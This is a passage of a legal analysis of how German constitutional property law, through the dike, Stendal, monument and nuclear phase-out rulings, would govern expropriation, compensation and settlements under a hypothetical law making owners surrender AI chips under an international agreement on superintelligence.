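A chip surrender law must specify how the chips are taken, as well as the compensation. It could transfer title to certain chips to the federal government on the day it enters into force, which is expropriation by statute. Or it could empower an agency to order each owner to hand over particular chips, which is expropriation by order. The Basic Law mentions both forms, but the Constitutional Court allows expropriation by statute only in narrow cases.

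### Why the form matters to owners

In the dispute over Hamburg's dikes, the city's government, the Senate, argued that parliament was free to choose between taking by statute and taking by order, and that courts could not review this choice because it was a matter of legislative technique. The Bundesverfassungsgericht disagreed, mainly because owners have fewer legal remedies when a statute takes their property directly.

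Article 19(4) of the Basic Law guarantees access to the courts against acts of public authority, but the Court does not count legislation as such an act. An owner who receives an order can ask an administrative court to examine whether the authority needs that particular property. If the statute itself transfers the property, there is no order to challenge, and the state may already have taken steps that are hard to undo.

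Such owners can still file a constitutional complaint, but the Court did not think this makes up for the loss. The complaint did not yet exist when the Basic Law came into force, so the Basic Law's drafters cannot have relied on it as a substitute. The Constitutional Court is also not meant to establish facts as an administrative court of first instance does. Normally parliament makes the expropriation law and someone else applies it, and the Court regards this division as part of the protection of property. When parliament picks out the plots itself, it is doing administrative work in the form of a law.

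The Court also argued from history that the Basic Law took over expropriation by statute from the Weimar courts so that owners would be compensated in such cases too, not to give parliament a general power to take property. That reading is a little strained, since Article 14(3) names both forms of expropriation without ranking them, but the argument about access to the courts is good enough without it.

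The judgment left open whether a statute may expropriate one particular person. Hamburg's law listed some plots individually, but it covered all owners of dike land. A chip surrender law that took a single company's hardware would raise the question again.

Unlike a private owner, a town cannot invoke Article 14 when a statute takes its land. A model answer from FU Berlin reaches this conclusion in an exam case about a railway bypass, where a town loses orchard plots, because the article protects "not private property but the property of private persons". By the same reasoning, a city could not use Article 14 to resist losing its own AI chips, even if it held them only as an investment.

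### Why Hamburg's law passed

The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted Hamburg's law as an exception because the 1962 flood had created an extraordinary situation. The city had to secure the existing dikes and build a comprehensive new system at once. Hamburg's Senate persuaded the court that individual expropriations would have delayed this work considerably.

The main obstacle was that rights in the dike land were of many kinds and partly obscure. The Senate considered the ownership of about 30 hectares unresolved. Hamburg had been trying for years to clarify the titles. Doing so plot by plot would have required an unusually large number of transactions, each involving the owners, the land registry and the surveyors. The Court thought this would have taken many years, and the Senate spoke of several decades.

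It also helped that the dikes determined which plots were affected, so parliament had little opportunity to single out owners. The law made exceptions, such as for the ground under buildings larger than ten square metres, and provided follow-up procedures for cases that did not fit.

Even so, the statute took more land than an authority could have taken, because some plots extended beyond the dike and an authority may expropriate only the land it needs. Parliament could not limit the taking to "the part under the dike", since an expropriation must identify its object exactly and there was no time to survey every plot. It therefore took whole plots and provided for the surplus to be separated later and normally returned to the former owner. The Court accepted this as a temporary restriction because the city never meant to keep the surplus.

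Expropriation by statute must still meet the other conditions. It must be the last resort, so it is unlawful if the state can achieve its purpose with a milder measure, such as acquiring a limited right in the property. The Court decides this for itself, but it overrides parliament's value judgements only if they are clearly refutable, obviously wrong or contrary to the values of the Basic Law. Hamburg could in theory have bought all the land, but the Court thought it obvious that this would not have worked everywhere in a reasonable time.

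Expropriation must be a last resort, which is a problem for a chip surrender law whether the taking is by statute or by order. The draft agreement lets owners keep title while they move their chips to monitored facilities. A German law that took title would therefore need a reason why monitoring or custody was not enough in Germany, and the agreement would not provide one.

### The Stendal bypass

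The Court returned to the subject on 17 July 1996, in a decision on a railway line around the town of Stendal in eastern Germany (BVerfGE 95, 1). An authority normally approves the plan for such a line after a long administrative procedure, but the federal parliament approved this one by a statute of October 1993, with the plan attached in twelve annexes.

*Verfassungsrechtliche Zulässigkeit planfeststellender Gesetze* (2016), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes how the law came about. A planning company drew up the plan for the government, and the public could inspect and discuss it, much as in the ordinary procedure. The bill reached parliament in October 1992. The government argued that the ordinary procedure would take at least another year for this section because the line affected so many interests. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's committee report,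 the law would considerably shorten the time to building approval. The bill then took about a year to pass.

The Stendal law determined which plots the state would need and left the expropriations themselves to separate, later proceedings. This makes the case a weaker precedent for a law that transfers title directly. But an owner can do little in the later proceedings once a statute has fixed the route. The owner cannot require an administrative court to refer the statute to the Constitutional Court. In a constitutional complaint, the owner can rely only on fundamental rights, whereas an administrative court would also check compliance with ordinary planning law.

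The challengers objected that parliament had intruded on the administration's work and deprived people of effective legal protection. A Chinese translation of the decision, 德國聯邦憲法法院's *「史坦達南環鐵路」裁定* (1996), also gives the federal government's reply that the constitution does not always reserve planning approval to the administration and that Article 19(4) does not promise the greatest possible legal protection in every case.

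The Court upheld the law but set two conditions, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote. First, the separation of powers requires parliament to have good reasons in the individual case for taking over an administrative decision, for instance because carrying out the project quickly is especially important to the public. Second, if the plan leads to expropriations, there must also be weighty reasons to think that an administrative procedure would seriously harm the public good and that only a statute could prevent this. The administration still has to prepare the plan. The Court then checks whether parliament established the relevant facts correctly and completely and weighed all the interests in a comprehensible way.

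The Stendal decision looks more generous than the dike judgment, since one year is much less than several decades. This is partly because the Stendal law left the actual taking to the authorities. Its supporters could also point to the unusual period, as the stated aim was to create uniform living conditions across the recently reunified country. Such laws remained rare. The research service found one more, for a section of motorway near Wismar in 1994, and none passed for the sake of speed between then and 2016.

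Parliament has also reserved the choice of a nuclear waste site to itself, this time to give the decision more democratic legitimacy. A legislator's wish for the same legitimacy would not by itself justify taking AI chips by statute, because the Stendal test concerns the harm that an administrative procedure would cause. Parliament can express its political support just as well in a law that empowers an agency.

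### Would a 120-day deadline be enough?

The government could argue that the draft agreement's 120-day deadline for moving chips into declared facilities is even more urgent than the flood defences were. If owners sued one by one, Germany might miss the deadline, other countries might doubt its commitment, and some owners might use the delay to hide or export their chips.

The argument has some force, but the comparison with Hamburg mostly favours the owners. Ownership of chips is usually much simpler than ownership of old dike land, and an agency can order the delivery of a server without first having it surveyed. Some companies lease their chips or have pledged them to a bank, but their contracts and invoices will generally show this.

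A statute would also save less time than it did in Hamburg, where the dikes stayed in place and the city could start building on them once it had the necessary rights. Transferring title to a chip does not switch it off or move it to another building. Officials would still have to find the chips and, if an owner refused, issue an order to hand them over. The statute would remove the owner's normal legal protection while giving the state little more than formal ownership.

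The requirement to identify the property exactly is also harder to meet for chips than for land. Hamburg could use the land register and a list of plots. Under the draft, whether a chip belongs to a covered cluster can depend on its connections and on whether it shares a workload with other chips. If title passed automatically on 1 March, an owner with 18 H100s in two buildings might not know whether the state now owned all of them or none. Parliament could avoid this by listing models and serial numbers, but it would first have to locate the chips.

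The government would also be partly responsible for the deadline, because Germany would have agreed to the 120 days, whereas Hamburg had no say in the threat from the sea. A court would probably not accept that the government can reduce legal protection at home simply by agreeing to a short deadline with other states. It should be more sympathetic if those states refused to give Germany longer and the danger was real.

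The draft's slower timetable does not much strengthen the case for a statute either. The largest clusters come first, but they are few enough that the authorities can easily send each owner an order. The number of small clusters would be a better argument for a statute, but their owners would also have the most time.

A more moderate solution would be for the statute to ban sales, exports and relocation from the first day, and for the agency to decide about title later. The ban would restrict owners without expropriating them and would address most of the risk of evasion. Under general administrative law, parliament can also provide that a lawsuit does not suspend the agency's order, although a court can restore the suspension in an individual case. Unless it does, the owner would have to hand over the chips while the lawsuit is pending, but a judge would still review the facts.

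Expropriation by statute would be easier to defend if the agency had already registered every cluster, thousands of owners were resisting in the same way, and the courts could not decide the cases before serious harm occurred. A 120-day deadline alone does not show that any of these conditions is met.

### Models for taking by order

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Landbeschaffung für Aufgaben der Verteidigung (Landbeschaffungsgesetz)* (1955) is a detailed model for taking by order. The West German government drafted this Land Procurement Act to obtain land for its new armed forces. The Act was also meant to fulfil treaties about foreign troops stationed in the country, so it shows how a domestic law can carry out an international obligation.

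Under the draft, the government has to try to buy the land first and may expropriate only if this fails. The responsible federal ministry must apply for the expropriation order to an authority of the state (*Land*) where the property lies. That authority conducts the proceedings, although the federal government may give it instructions in urgent cases. The decision is therefore made by an authority that did not ask for the land. For chips, a security ministry could apply and a different agency could decide.

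The authority draws up a list of the affected plots and displays it for four weeks, during which owners and others with rights in the land can object. It may take full ownership only if a lesser right would not be enough. If a lesser right would be unfair to the owner, the owner can demand that the state take the whole property. The draft sets compensation at the "common value", an older term for market value, and adds payments for some other losses. Owners can sue over the amount of compensation in the civil courts within a month, even when it is for damage that officials cause while surveying the land.

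These steps could fit into 120 days, at least for large owners. An agency could spend 30 days on purchase offers, display its list for 28, decide within the next 17, and use the remaining 45 for transport. This schedule would be too tight for hundreds of small clusters, so the law might shorten the display period or begin with the largest owners. Publishing the location of every cluster would be a security risk, so the agency should probably notify owners individually.

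The Deutscher Bundestag text covers land, but when the state takes a plot, it can also take the owner's accessories on it. A data centre's servers might count as accessories, so a law on land could in principle reach some AI chips. The taking would still have to serve defence or one of the related purposes in the draft, and an agreement to limit AI development is not a treaty about stationing troops.

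Several other laws have allowed the state to take movable goods or companies. The table describes the powers as parliament originally created them or, for energy, as it extended them in 2022.

| Law | When the state may act | What it may take | Use for AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Requisitioning Act, 1956 | For defence, to avert a danger to the state's existence or democratic order, or to meet obligations to foreign forces in Germany | The use or ownership of movable goods, among other things | Possible if the armed forces need computing power, doubtful for an AI agreement |
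| Bank rescue takeover act, 2009 | To secure the stability of the financial market | Mainly shares in financial companies | None, as the government could begin proceedings only until mid-2009 |
| Energy Security Act, 2022 amendments | To secure the energy supply | Shares in companies that run critical energy facilities, among other things | None for chips as such |
| Bavarian infection protection act, 2020 | After the state government declared a health emergency | Medical, nursing and sanitary supplies | None, as the act expired at the end of 2020 |

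The Federal Requisitioning Act comes closest to covering the surrender of AI chips. Chips are movable goods, and someone who believes that superintelligence could destroy humanity might well call it a danger to the state's existence. But the act is designed to supply the state with things it needs, such as lorries for the army. Using it to remove a whole class of goods from the market for decades would go well beyond that purpose, and courts would probably expect parliament itself to decide on such a large intervention.

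In the bank act, Parliament authorised the government to expropriate shares by regulation instead of taking them itself. Expropriation had to be at market value and a last resort. The government never used this power, not even for Hypo Real Estate. The act also required the state to return a rescued company to private ownership once it was stable, and to give the expropriated shareholders priority as buyers. A chip surrender law needs a similar provision if the agreement might end.

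The Bavarian act shows how little a law needs to contain to let the state seize goods in an emergency, but it is hard to copy for AI chips. Masks and ventilators were scarce, and hospitals needed them immediately. A chip surrender law would apply for much longer, and to goods that the state mostly does not intend to use, so vague rules would be harder to justify.

### Could the treaty-approval act take the chips?

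Article 59(2) of the Basic Law requires parliament to approve, by federal statute, any treaty that regulates Germany's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation. An agreement on AI chips would almost certainly do both. The statute allows the government to ratify the treaty and gives its provisions effect in German law.

An approval act is a federal statute, so the wording of Article 14(3) does not prevent it from expropriating someone. But a treaty provision can expropriate only if it is specific enough to apply to owners directly, and most of the draft agreement is addressed to states. A duty on Germany to locate and consolidate clusters does not transfer any company's property, even after the duty is approved.

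If the treaty did transfer title directly, the approval act would be an expropriation by statute, with all the difficulties described above, and would need a compensation rule. The draft agreement contains none. Parliament cannot amend a treaty's text when approving it, but it could add compensation provisions to the approval act.

A separate implementing law, or a clearly separate implementing part of the approval act, is therefore better. Parliament can vote on the approval act and a separate law on the same day. A separate law is also easier to change when chip prices fall or the agreement's threshold moves, and it lets the agency start registering chips before the treaty enters into force.

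Owners could challenge a treaty-based taking of their chips by filing a constitutional complaint against the act approving the treaty. In its 1957 decision on the Washington Agreement, which concerned German assets in Switzerland (BVerfGE 6, 290), the Constitutional Court accepted that individuals can file such a complaint if the treaty directly affects their rights.

Germany has treated property differently when foreign powers took it. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Order of the First Senate of 13 January 1976* (1976) concerned a 1969 law on reparation losses. During and after the Second World War, the victorious powers confiscated German assets abroad and removed or destroyed industrial plants in Germany. A company and other complainants challenged the law's rules on compensation, and the Court rejected their complaints.

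The government could not rely on that case to avoid paying chip owners. There, the victorious powers had taken the property, and the German law dealt only with relief afterwards. With a chip surrender law, a German agency would take the chips under a German statute, even if it immediately sent them abroad. The case is more comparable to one where a German company keeps chips in a foreign data centre and the authorities there seize them under their own law. The linking clause does not bind a foreign parliament, so the company would first have to look to that country's rules on compensation.

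### Getting the chips back

In the dike judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht said that a right to undo an expropriation, if the Basic Law gives one at all, exists only where the state never carries out the project or does not need the property. In 1974 the Court recognised such a right in a case about land (BVerfGE 38, 175). If the state does not fulfil the purpose of the expropriation, the former owner can reclaim the land under Article 14 itself, even without a statute that provides for it.

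This right does not cover every later change of plan. Hamburg's law returned certain plots if the city stopped using them for flood protection before a deadline, originally the start of 1968 and later the start of 1976. Some owners complained that the city would keep any dike it gave up after that. The Court did not object, because those dikes would have served their purpose by then.

Whether the former owners can reclaim stored chips depends largely on when the agreement ends. If Germany collects the chips in advance and the agreement never enters into force, the state has not achieved the purpose of the expropriation, and the owners should get their chips back. If the agreement works for eight years and then ends, the storage has served its purpose for that time, and the former owners would have a weak constitutional claim, although the state might be left with a lot of old hardware. An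 agreement that collapses after three months is harder to classify, because the state has stored the chips for a short time but has hardly achieved a halt to AI development. The 1974 case was about land, but its reasoning rests on the guarantee of property, so it should in principle apply to chips.

Long storage also raises the question of why the state needed title. Under the dike judgment, the state may take full ownership only for a lasting project. If an authority can foresee that it will need land only temporarily, it must use a lease or a similar arrangement. Hamburg was allowed to take some dikes that would soon be redundant, but only because the need was urgent and the law provided for their return. A halt of several decades is lasting, and longer than the useful life of a chip. If parliament expects the agreement to last only two or three years, it should leave title with the owners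 and provide for custody.

The land under the Berlin Wall is a prominent German example of an expropriation whose purpose lapsed. East Germany had expropriated the land to build the Wall. According to a bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the Property Act did not return these plots after reunification, because it generally reversed only takings with no compensation or with less than East German citizens would normally receive. The owners of the Wall plots had usually had a right to compensation under East German defence laws. How to treat these plots was, according to the bill, central to the credibility of the rule of law. In 1996 parliament let the former owners buy the land back at a quarter of its market value.

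A chip surrender law should set in advance what owners must pay to get their chips back, because chips lose value much faster than land. Suppose the state pays $20 million for 1,000 chips, and they are worth $4 million when the agreement ends five years later. If the owner had to repay the full compensation, the right to return would be worthless. If the owner paid nothing, the state would lose both the money and the chips. It would be fairer to let the owner buy them at their current value, with a lower price if poor storage had damaged them. If the agreement fails before it enters into force, the owner should be able to repay the compensation, take back the chips, and claim the cost of transport and the interruption.

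The law should also set a deadline for exercising the right and require the agency to record which chips came from whom. Most owners would probably accept another chip of the same model and condition, but the agency cannot offer one if it has destroyed or sold them all.

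## What owners are owed when the measure is not an expropriation

A chip surrender law could leave title with the owners but ban them from running their chips, or order them to destroy the chips on site. The linking clause would not apply to either measure, but parliament might still have to provide a settlement to keep the burden on owners proportionate. The Constitutional Court set the rules for when a settlement is required in two cases, one about expensive books and the other about a protected villa, and later applied them to nuclear power plants.

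### Expensive books in small editions

Publishers, librarians and officials had been fighting over free copies for libraries since about 1860, according to *Der Streit um die Rechtmäßigkeit der gesetzlich geregelten Ablieferungspflicht*, a history of the dispute. On 14 July 1981, the Constitutional Court ruled on a delivery rule in the state of Hesse and had no objection to free delivery of ordinary books. A publisher who prints 5,000 copies of a €20 novel loses very little by giving one away.

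But Hesse made no exception for works that a publisher had produced at great expense and in very small numbers. If an art publisher prints 20 portfolios to sell for €3,000 each, it must give away a twentieth of the edition. The Court considered this burden disproportionate, because such publishers take a considerable financial risk to bring out works that might otherwise not appear. It also found that the rule treated publishers unequally, since the same duty cost some almost nothing and others a great deal.

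The state could still collect the expensive books, but it could no longer demand all of them for free. Baden-Württemberg's current rule shows how little a law needs to add. According to the town of Gerlingen in that state, publishers can ask the state library to reimburse their costs if free delivery would be unreasonable, for example because they produced very few copies.

A chip law could burden owners just as unevenly. An order to switch off a thousand chips could ruin a small firm that owns nothing else, while a cloud company may be able to move the work elsewhere.

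### The protected villa

The 1999 decision on historic monuments (BVerfGE 100, 226) concerned an industrial firm that wanted to demolish a nineteenth-century villa on its land. According to Quimbee's *Monument Protection Act Case*, the authorities in Rhineland-Palatinate refused permission under the state's monument protection act. The act allowed demolition only where the public interest required it, regardless of the owner's interests.

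Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Auswirkungen der Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 2.3.1999 zum rheinland-pfälzischen Denkmalschutzrecht* (2000), written by the state parliament's research service, analyses the decision. Preserving monuments is a legitimate aim, and most owners of old buildings have to accept the restrictions without payment. The restrictions were a problem for buildings that no longer have any sensible use, because their owners get almost no private benefit from them. The Constitutional Court thought that such a legal position comes close to no longer deserving the name "property".

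The Court found the provision unconstitutional because it did not rule out unreasonable burdens and contained no precautions against them. The Court did not say exactly where a burden becomes unreasonable. It gave the state until 30 June 2001 to replace the provision.

The act did have a salvatory clause that promised money, but this was not enough. The Constitutional Court set three requirements for settlement rules:

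- Parliament must first try to avoid the excessive burden in practice, through exceptions, exemptions, transition periods or technical and administrative measures. Article 14 protects the owner's hold on the thing itself, so the state may not go straight to money.
- A statute must provide for the settlement. Defining property is parliament's task, and so is deciding on public spending.
- The authority must decide on the settlement when it imposes the restriction, at least on whether the owner is entitled to one. The amount can follow later.

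The third requirement matters because owners must challenge an unlawful restriction itself and cannot accept it and ask for money afterwards. They can hardly decide whether to sue without knowing whether money will follow. If a statute goes too far and provides no settlement, the restriction is invalid, and the constitution does not give the owner a claim to payment.

The research service of the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz doubted that the state's nature conservation act met these requirements. The act allowed exemptions for "unintended hardship", but the service pointed out that such a clause covers only unusual cases that the legislator did not foresee. It does not help an owner whose planned use of the land is what the act was meant to prevent. A chip law that banned all large private clusters and included a similar clause would have the same problem, because parliament would have intended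 the hardship that most owners suffered.

The conservation act also let owners require the state to take over land they could no longer reasonably keep. The service thought this fell short too, because it did not give priority to preserving the owner's property. That seems rather strict when no milder solution exists, but it is a reason not to treat a buy-out offer as a substitute for exceptions.

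In the nuclear judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) limited settlements to cases where the public interest justifies the restriction in principle and the only problem is that it burdens certain owners too heavily. Parliament has to drop an unnecessary restriction even if it is willing to pay the owners.

### From phase-out to extension and back

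In 2000 and 2001 the federal government negotiated an end to nuclear power with the energy companies, and an act of April 2002 put the agreement into law. Until then, operators could run their plants without a time limit. The act gave each plant a fixed volume of electricity that it could still produce, after which it had to shut down. Together the volumes came to 2,623,310 gigawatt-hours, about what one reactor would produce in 262 years. The negotiators had based them on a lifetime of 32 years per plant, long enough for operators to recover their investment and make an adequate profit. The act set no final shutdown date, and operators could transfer volumes from older plants to newer ones.

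A new government saw nuclear energy as a bridge to other sources. On 28 October 2010 the Bundestag allowed the plants to generate more than 1,804 additional terawatt-hours (one terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours). This was almost twice what remained of their 2002 allowances and extended their lifetimes by about twelve years on average.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck Japan and led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima plant. Five days later, the German environment ministry announced a moratorium on nuclear energy. An act of 31 July 2011 cancelled the 2010 allowances and, for the first time, set shutdown dates for every plant, without providing any payment. A first group of plants lost the right to produce electricity on 6 August 2011, less than eight months after the extension came into force.

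### Why the state could cancel the extension for free

The Federal Constitutional Court required no settlement for the 1,804 cancelled terawatt-hours, although they were by far the operators' largest loss and the court acknowledged that the interference was very extensive.

The main reason was that the operators had not paid for the allowances or given up anything in return, and parliament had granted them for reasons of energy, climate and economic policy, not to make up for an earlier restriction. The allowances therefore had only weak protection as property, and the few months before the moratorium were too short for the operators to have permanently adapted their business to them. The cancellation also benefited the public by sparing it an average of twelve years of risk per plant and reducing the amount of nuclear waste.

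The operators objected that parliament had contradicted itself, because it had known and accepted the risks in 2010 and Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the safety of German plants. The Court replied that whether to tolerate a high-risk technology is largely a political decision, which may depend on what the public is willing to accept. When a disaster is very unlikely but would be enormous, parliament may react to an event that changes only people's awareness of the risk.

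A government that restricted AI chips could use this reasoning, since many of the feared harms are also extreme and hard to estimate. But the Federal Constitutional Court added that a wish to follow changed public opinion will often not justify a sudden change of policy that devalues protected investments. Such a change must serve weighty public interests, based on risks that one can realistically identify.

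### Why the volumes from 2002 were different

When the first group of plants shut down, they had about 131,000 gigawatt-hours of their 2002 allotment left. Mülheim-Kärlich, which had closed earlier, had another 99,150. The companies could use part of this at their other plants, but the new shutdown dates did not leave all of them enough time to do so. The judgment gives the following projections.

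| Company | Volume it could no longer use itself | Share of its 2002 volumes | Share of what it had left at the end of 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vattenfall | 45,890–46,651 GWh | about 30% | about 66% |
| RWE | 35,821–42,079 GWh | 5–6% | 19–22% |
| E.ON | None, with over 35,000 GWh of capacity to spare | – | – |
| EnBW | None, with at least 9,000 GWh to spare | – | – |

Together, Vattenfall and RWE stood to lose less than a twentieth of the amount that parliament could cancel without compensation. The Federal Constitutional Court still found this loss unreasonable, mainly because of what the state had promised.

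The 2002 volumes were the core of a transitional arrangement. They compensated the operators for losing the unlimited use of plants they had built and maintained largely with their own money. The government had also promised to leave the plants undisturbed for the remaining period. Once parliament has given such an assurance, it can withdraw it early only if keeping it threatens serious harm to important public interests, and a new judgment of the risks is not enough by itself.

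Here it did not. The unusable volumes equaled about eight and a half years of output from a single reactor, compared with the 262 years allotted in 2002. Parliament could have avoided the problem by arranging the individual shutdown dates differently, without changing the final phase-out date.

The act also treated the companies unequally. E.ON and EnBW could use their full electricity allowances, and the Court found no good reason why their competitors could not. Krümmel, a plant half owned by Vattenfall, would reach only 27.36 years of operation, while the other plants reached roughly 32. The government later mentioned safety, but nobody identified a specific, current defect at the plant. Krümmel had been idle for long periods, but the Court did not hold this against its owners, because before August 2011 they had no deadline and no reason to hurry.

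The Federal Constitutional Court did not think Vattenfall and RWE could reasonably be expected to rely on selling their surplus to the other two companies, although they were free to do so. Those two were the only possible buyers. One had two thirds to three quarters of the purchasing power, and neither needed the volumes badly, so the buyers could more or less dictate the price.

This finding matters for AI chips because a ban might let owners sell only to a few monitored operators. If two operators were the only lawful buyers and thousands of chips came onto the market at once, the right to sell would be worth little, and Parliament could not assume that this right replaced a settlement.

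The draft agreement on superintelligence may also treat owners unequally, because it makes small clusters move but generally not the largest data centres. Smaller owners would bear transport costs and downtime that the largest ones avoid. Unlike the treatment of Krümmel, this difference has an objective reason, since inspectors can more easily watch a few large sites. That reason explains why the chips have to move but not why their owners should pay for the move, so a law that covered their costs would be much safer legally.

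### Investments made in reliance on the extension

The 2011 act also failed to provide compensation for investments that operators had made because of the 2010 extension. Parliament could cancel the allowances without paying for lost production, but it had encouraged the operators to invest, and they did not have to expect it to change course within the same parliamentary term.

The Federal Constitutional Court limited this protection to investments made between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag passed the extension, and 16 March 2011, the date of the ministry's notice. The coalition agreement of October 2009 had already announced longer lifetimes, and the government's bill was before parliament by September 2010, but anyone who invested on that basis did so at their own risk. The protection applied even though lawyers disputed whether the extension was constitutional, because such disputes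 are common and only the Constitutional Court can settle them.

RWE, for example, argued that without the extension it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 and made no further improvements to it. The Court left it to parliament to define which investments qualified and how much the state owed for them. But it ruled that an operator that received a settlement for unusable 2002 volumes could not also claim for the investments it had made to produce them.

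Parliament could have let the affected plants run longer instead of paying their owners. It was entitled to refuse because it wanted a fast phase-out, but it then had to provide at least an adequate payment, which would not delay the phase-out. The same would probably apply if an international agreement left no time for a transition period. The deadline might justify shutting down the chips within 120 days, but it would be a poor reason for not paying the owners.

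### The long wait for payment

The Court declared the 2011 act partly incompatible with the Basic Law instead of void. The phase-out itself was constitutional, and the defects affected only marginal parts of it. Striking down the shutdown dates would have moved the law further from parliament's legitimate aim, and parliament could repair the defects in several ways. The dates therefore remained in force, and parliament had until 30 June 2018 to do so.

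The legislature could extend the lifetimes of some nuclear plants, make it possible for owners to sell their unused electricity volumes on reasonable terms, or pay compensation. The compensation had to be adequate but did not have to cover the full value of the lost volumes. For an expropriation, by contrast, owners usually receive market value.

Parliament chose payment in an amendment of 10 July 2018, but the attempt failed. The amendment was to take effect only when the European Commission approved it under state aid rules or gave a binding statement that it needed no approval. The Commission's competition department sent only a letter with an informal assessment. The environment ministry treated this as sufficient and announced that the amendment was in force.

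On 29 September 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court decided that an expressly non-binding letter did not count as a binding statement. People must be able to tell from a law when their rights begin, and according to the court's press release on the order, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), nobody could have foreseen that such a letter would count.

The settlement rules would have been unconstitutional even if they had taken effect. Companies could claim money only if they had first tried to sell their volumes on "adequate" terms. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state need not pay an owner who turns down a reasonable sale. But the companies could not know in advance which terms they had to accept, so they would have to take a bad price or risk getting nothing. The rules for Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, which had more than one owner,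 were also too vague. They limited the claim to two thirds or half of the volumes, and the companies feared that the authorities would make the deduction twice.

A chip law could easily repeat both mistakes. Its drafters might make the settlement depend on a decision by the agreement's Executive Council, or require owners to look for a buyer first. To avoid this, they would have to specify which decision counts and set a minimum price below which an owner may refuse to sell.

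In March 2021 the government and the four companies agreed on total compensation of about €2.4 billion, most of it for Vattenfall and RWE, and parliament put the agreement into law that summer. In return, the companies ended their lawsuits, including an international arbitration that Vattenfall had brought against Germany. The agreement came ten years after the moratorium. Unlike a large energy company, a start-up that has lost its only cluster probably can't wait that long.

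### When a settlement is due

No formula determines what owners are owed, but the cases show what the Federal Constitutional Court considers. One factor is whether the owner loses the property itself or only some of its uses, because the Court applies stricter standards of proportionality to an outright loss. Other factors can outweigh this one. Vattenfall and RWE won even though they kept their plants, but they received nothing for the cancelled 2010 allowances, although that cancellation looked more like a withdrawal of property.

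It also matters whether the owner is responsible for the danger. The Court cited its 2000 decision on contaminated land (BVerfGE 102, 1), which held that the authorities may require owners to clean up their land even if somebody else polluted it. But owners who did not cause the pollution or know about it should not normally have to pay more than the land is worth after the clean-up. An owner who bought the land knowing it was polluted may have to pay more. By the same reasoning, a company that used its chips to train a prohibited AI system has a much weaker claim than one that used them to design medicines.

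The Court also considers what it calls the social dimension of property. Parliament has more freedom to restrict property that affects many other people than property that mainly secures the owner's personal freedom. Nuclear plants are an extreme case, because they supply the public with energy, could cause a catastrophe, and leave waste that nobody knows how to dispose of. A government would argue that large AI clusters are similar. They do mostly belong to companies, and anyone who takes the risk of superintelligence seriously will think their use concerns everyone. But a reactor is dangerous whenever it runs, while most AI chips do harmless work most of the time. Their social dimension is therefore probably weaker than a reactor's, and even reactor owners received a settlement.

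The state's earlier promises were decisive in the nuclear case, and most chip owners have nothing comparable to the 2002 agreement. They can argue that buying and using chips was legal, but Article 14 does not generally protect companies against changes in the law that harm their business prospects. Their position is stronger if the law directly stops them from using the chips, because the Court then requires parliament to consider what they invested in reliance on the old rules.

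### Chips bought with public subsidy

Suppose the state paid 40 per cent of the price of a company's 1,000 H100s to encourage AI research in Germany, then banned their use two years later. The government might argue that the company has little to complain about, since taxpayers paid for much of the chips' price.

Public money had also supported nuclear energy for decades. The Federal Constitutional Court said that such support can give parliament more freedom to regulate the property, but does not devalue the property or the owner's right to use it for profit. The company would therefore keep its claim for the share of the chips it paid for with its own money. If the chips were worth $20 million before the ban, $12 million would be a sensible starting point for compensation.

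The subsidy can even help the owner, because it shows that the state wanted the investment. How much it helps depends on what form the promise took. A government strategy that welcomes new data centres resembles the coalition agreement of 2009, which nobody could rely on. A formal grant that requires the company to run the chips for five years is much closer to the agreement behind the 2002 volumes. It would be hard to justify a law that, two years into the grant, forbade the company to do what the grant required and offered nothing for the remaining three years. The law should also release such companies from any duty to repay the grant that arises because the chips stopped running.

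### Chips bought after the agreement was announced

A company that buys chips while parliament is debating a ban knowingly takes a risk, like someone who buys land known to be polluted. Paying such buyers in full would also encourage speculation, because they could buy chips cheaply from worried owners and claim the earlier price from the state.

It is less clear when this risk begins. In the nuclear judgment, the Court accepted that the formal introduction of a bill can weaken people's trust in the existing law. The ministry's notice of March 2011 ended the operators' trust before there was a bill to cancel the extension, but it came days after a disaster and announced a concrete measure. A newspaper report about talks between Washington and Beijing would not have this effect.

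The safest cut-off date is therefore the day the German bill is introduced. The government could try to set an earlier one by publishing an official notice that names the chips and the date from which buyers can no longer expect a settlement. It would be fair to date each purchase by its binding order rather than its delivery, because a company may be unable to get out of a contract it has signed.

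Late buyers keep some protection. Their chips are still property, so parliament would have to consider milder options for them too, such as letting them sell the chips abroad where the agreement allows it. The cut-off date applies only to settlements, so if the state takes title to the chips, it owes compensation regardless of when the owner bought them.

### Chips to be destroyed

A settlement is most likely to be necessary when lawfully bought chips are destroyed. The owner loses the chips completely, so the stricter standards apply, and an ordinary owner has done nothing to cause the danger.

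An order to destroy the chips would be unconstitutional, whatever settlement the owners received, if monitoring the chips would be equally effective. Parliament would need evidence that monitoring had failed, for instance because inspectors could not reliably tell permitted from prohibited work.

If destruction is necessary, the government could still cite the cancellation of the nuclear operators' 2010 allowances and argue that a grave risk justifies a large loss without payment. The comparison is weak because parliament had given the allowances away and could take them back, whereas the owners paid for their chips. The chips are more like the nuclear plants, whose operators were allowed in 2002 to produce enough electricity to recover their costs and earn a profit. Nobody challenged the 2002 act in the later case, so the Court never decided whether the constitution entitled the operators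 to that much, but parliament itself had treated it as part of a proportionate phase-out.

For chips, a similar transition might mean letting the owner run them under supervision until they have paid for themselves, perhaps for three or four years. An owner who gets this could not normally also claim money for the same investment. If the danger or the agreement allows no delay, the state will probably have to pay.

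A settlement can be lower than market value, which might tempt a government to order owners to destroy their chips instead of taking title to them. For 1,000 H100s worth $20 million, a settlement of $15 million would save $5 million. But the owner could argue that the sum was inadequate, and also unequal if the state paid other owners the full price for chips it kept. A government that paid nothing would save more at first, but would risk the kind of dispute that ended with Germany paying the nuclear operators €2.4 billion.

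## What happens when a law breaches the clause

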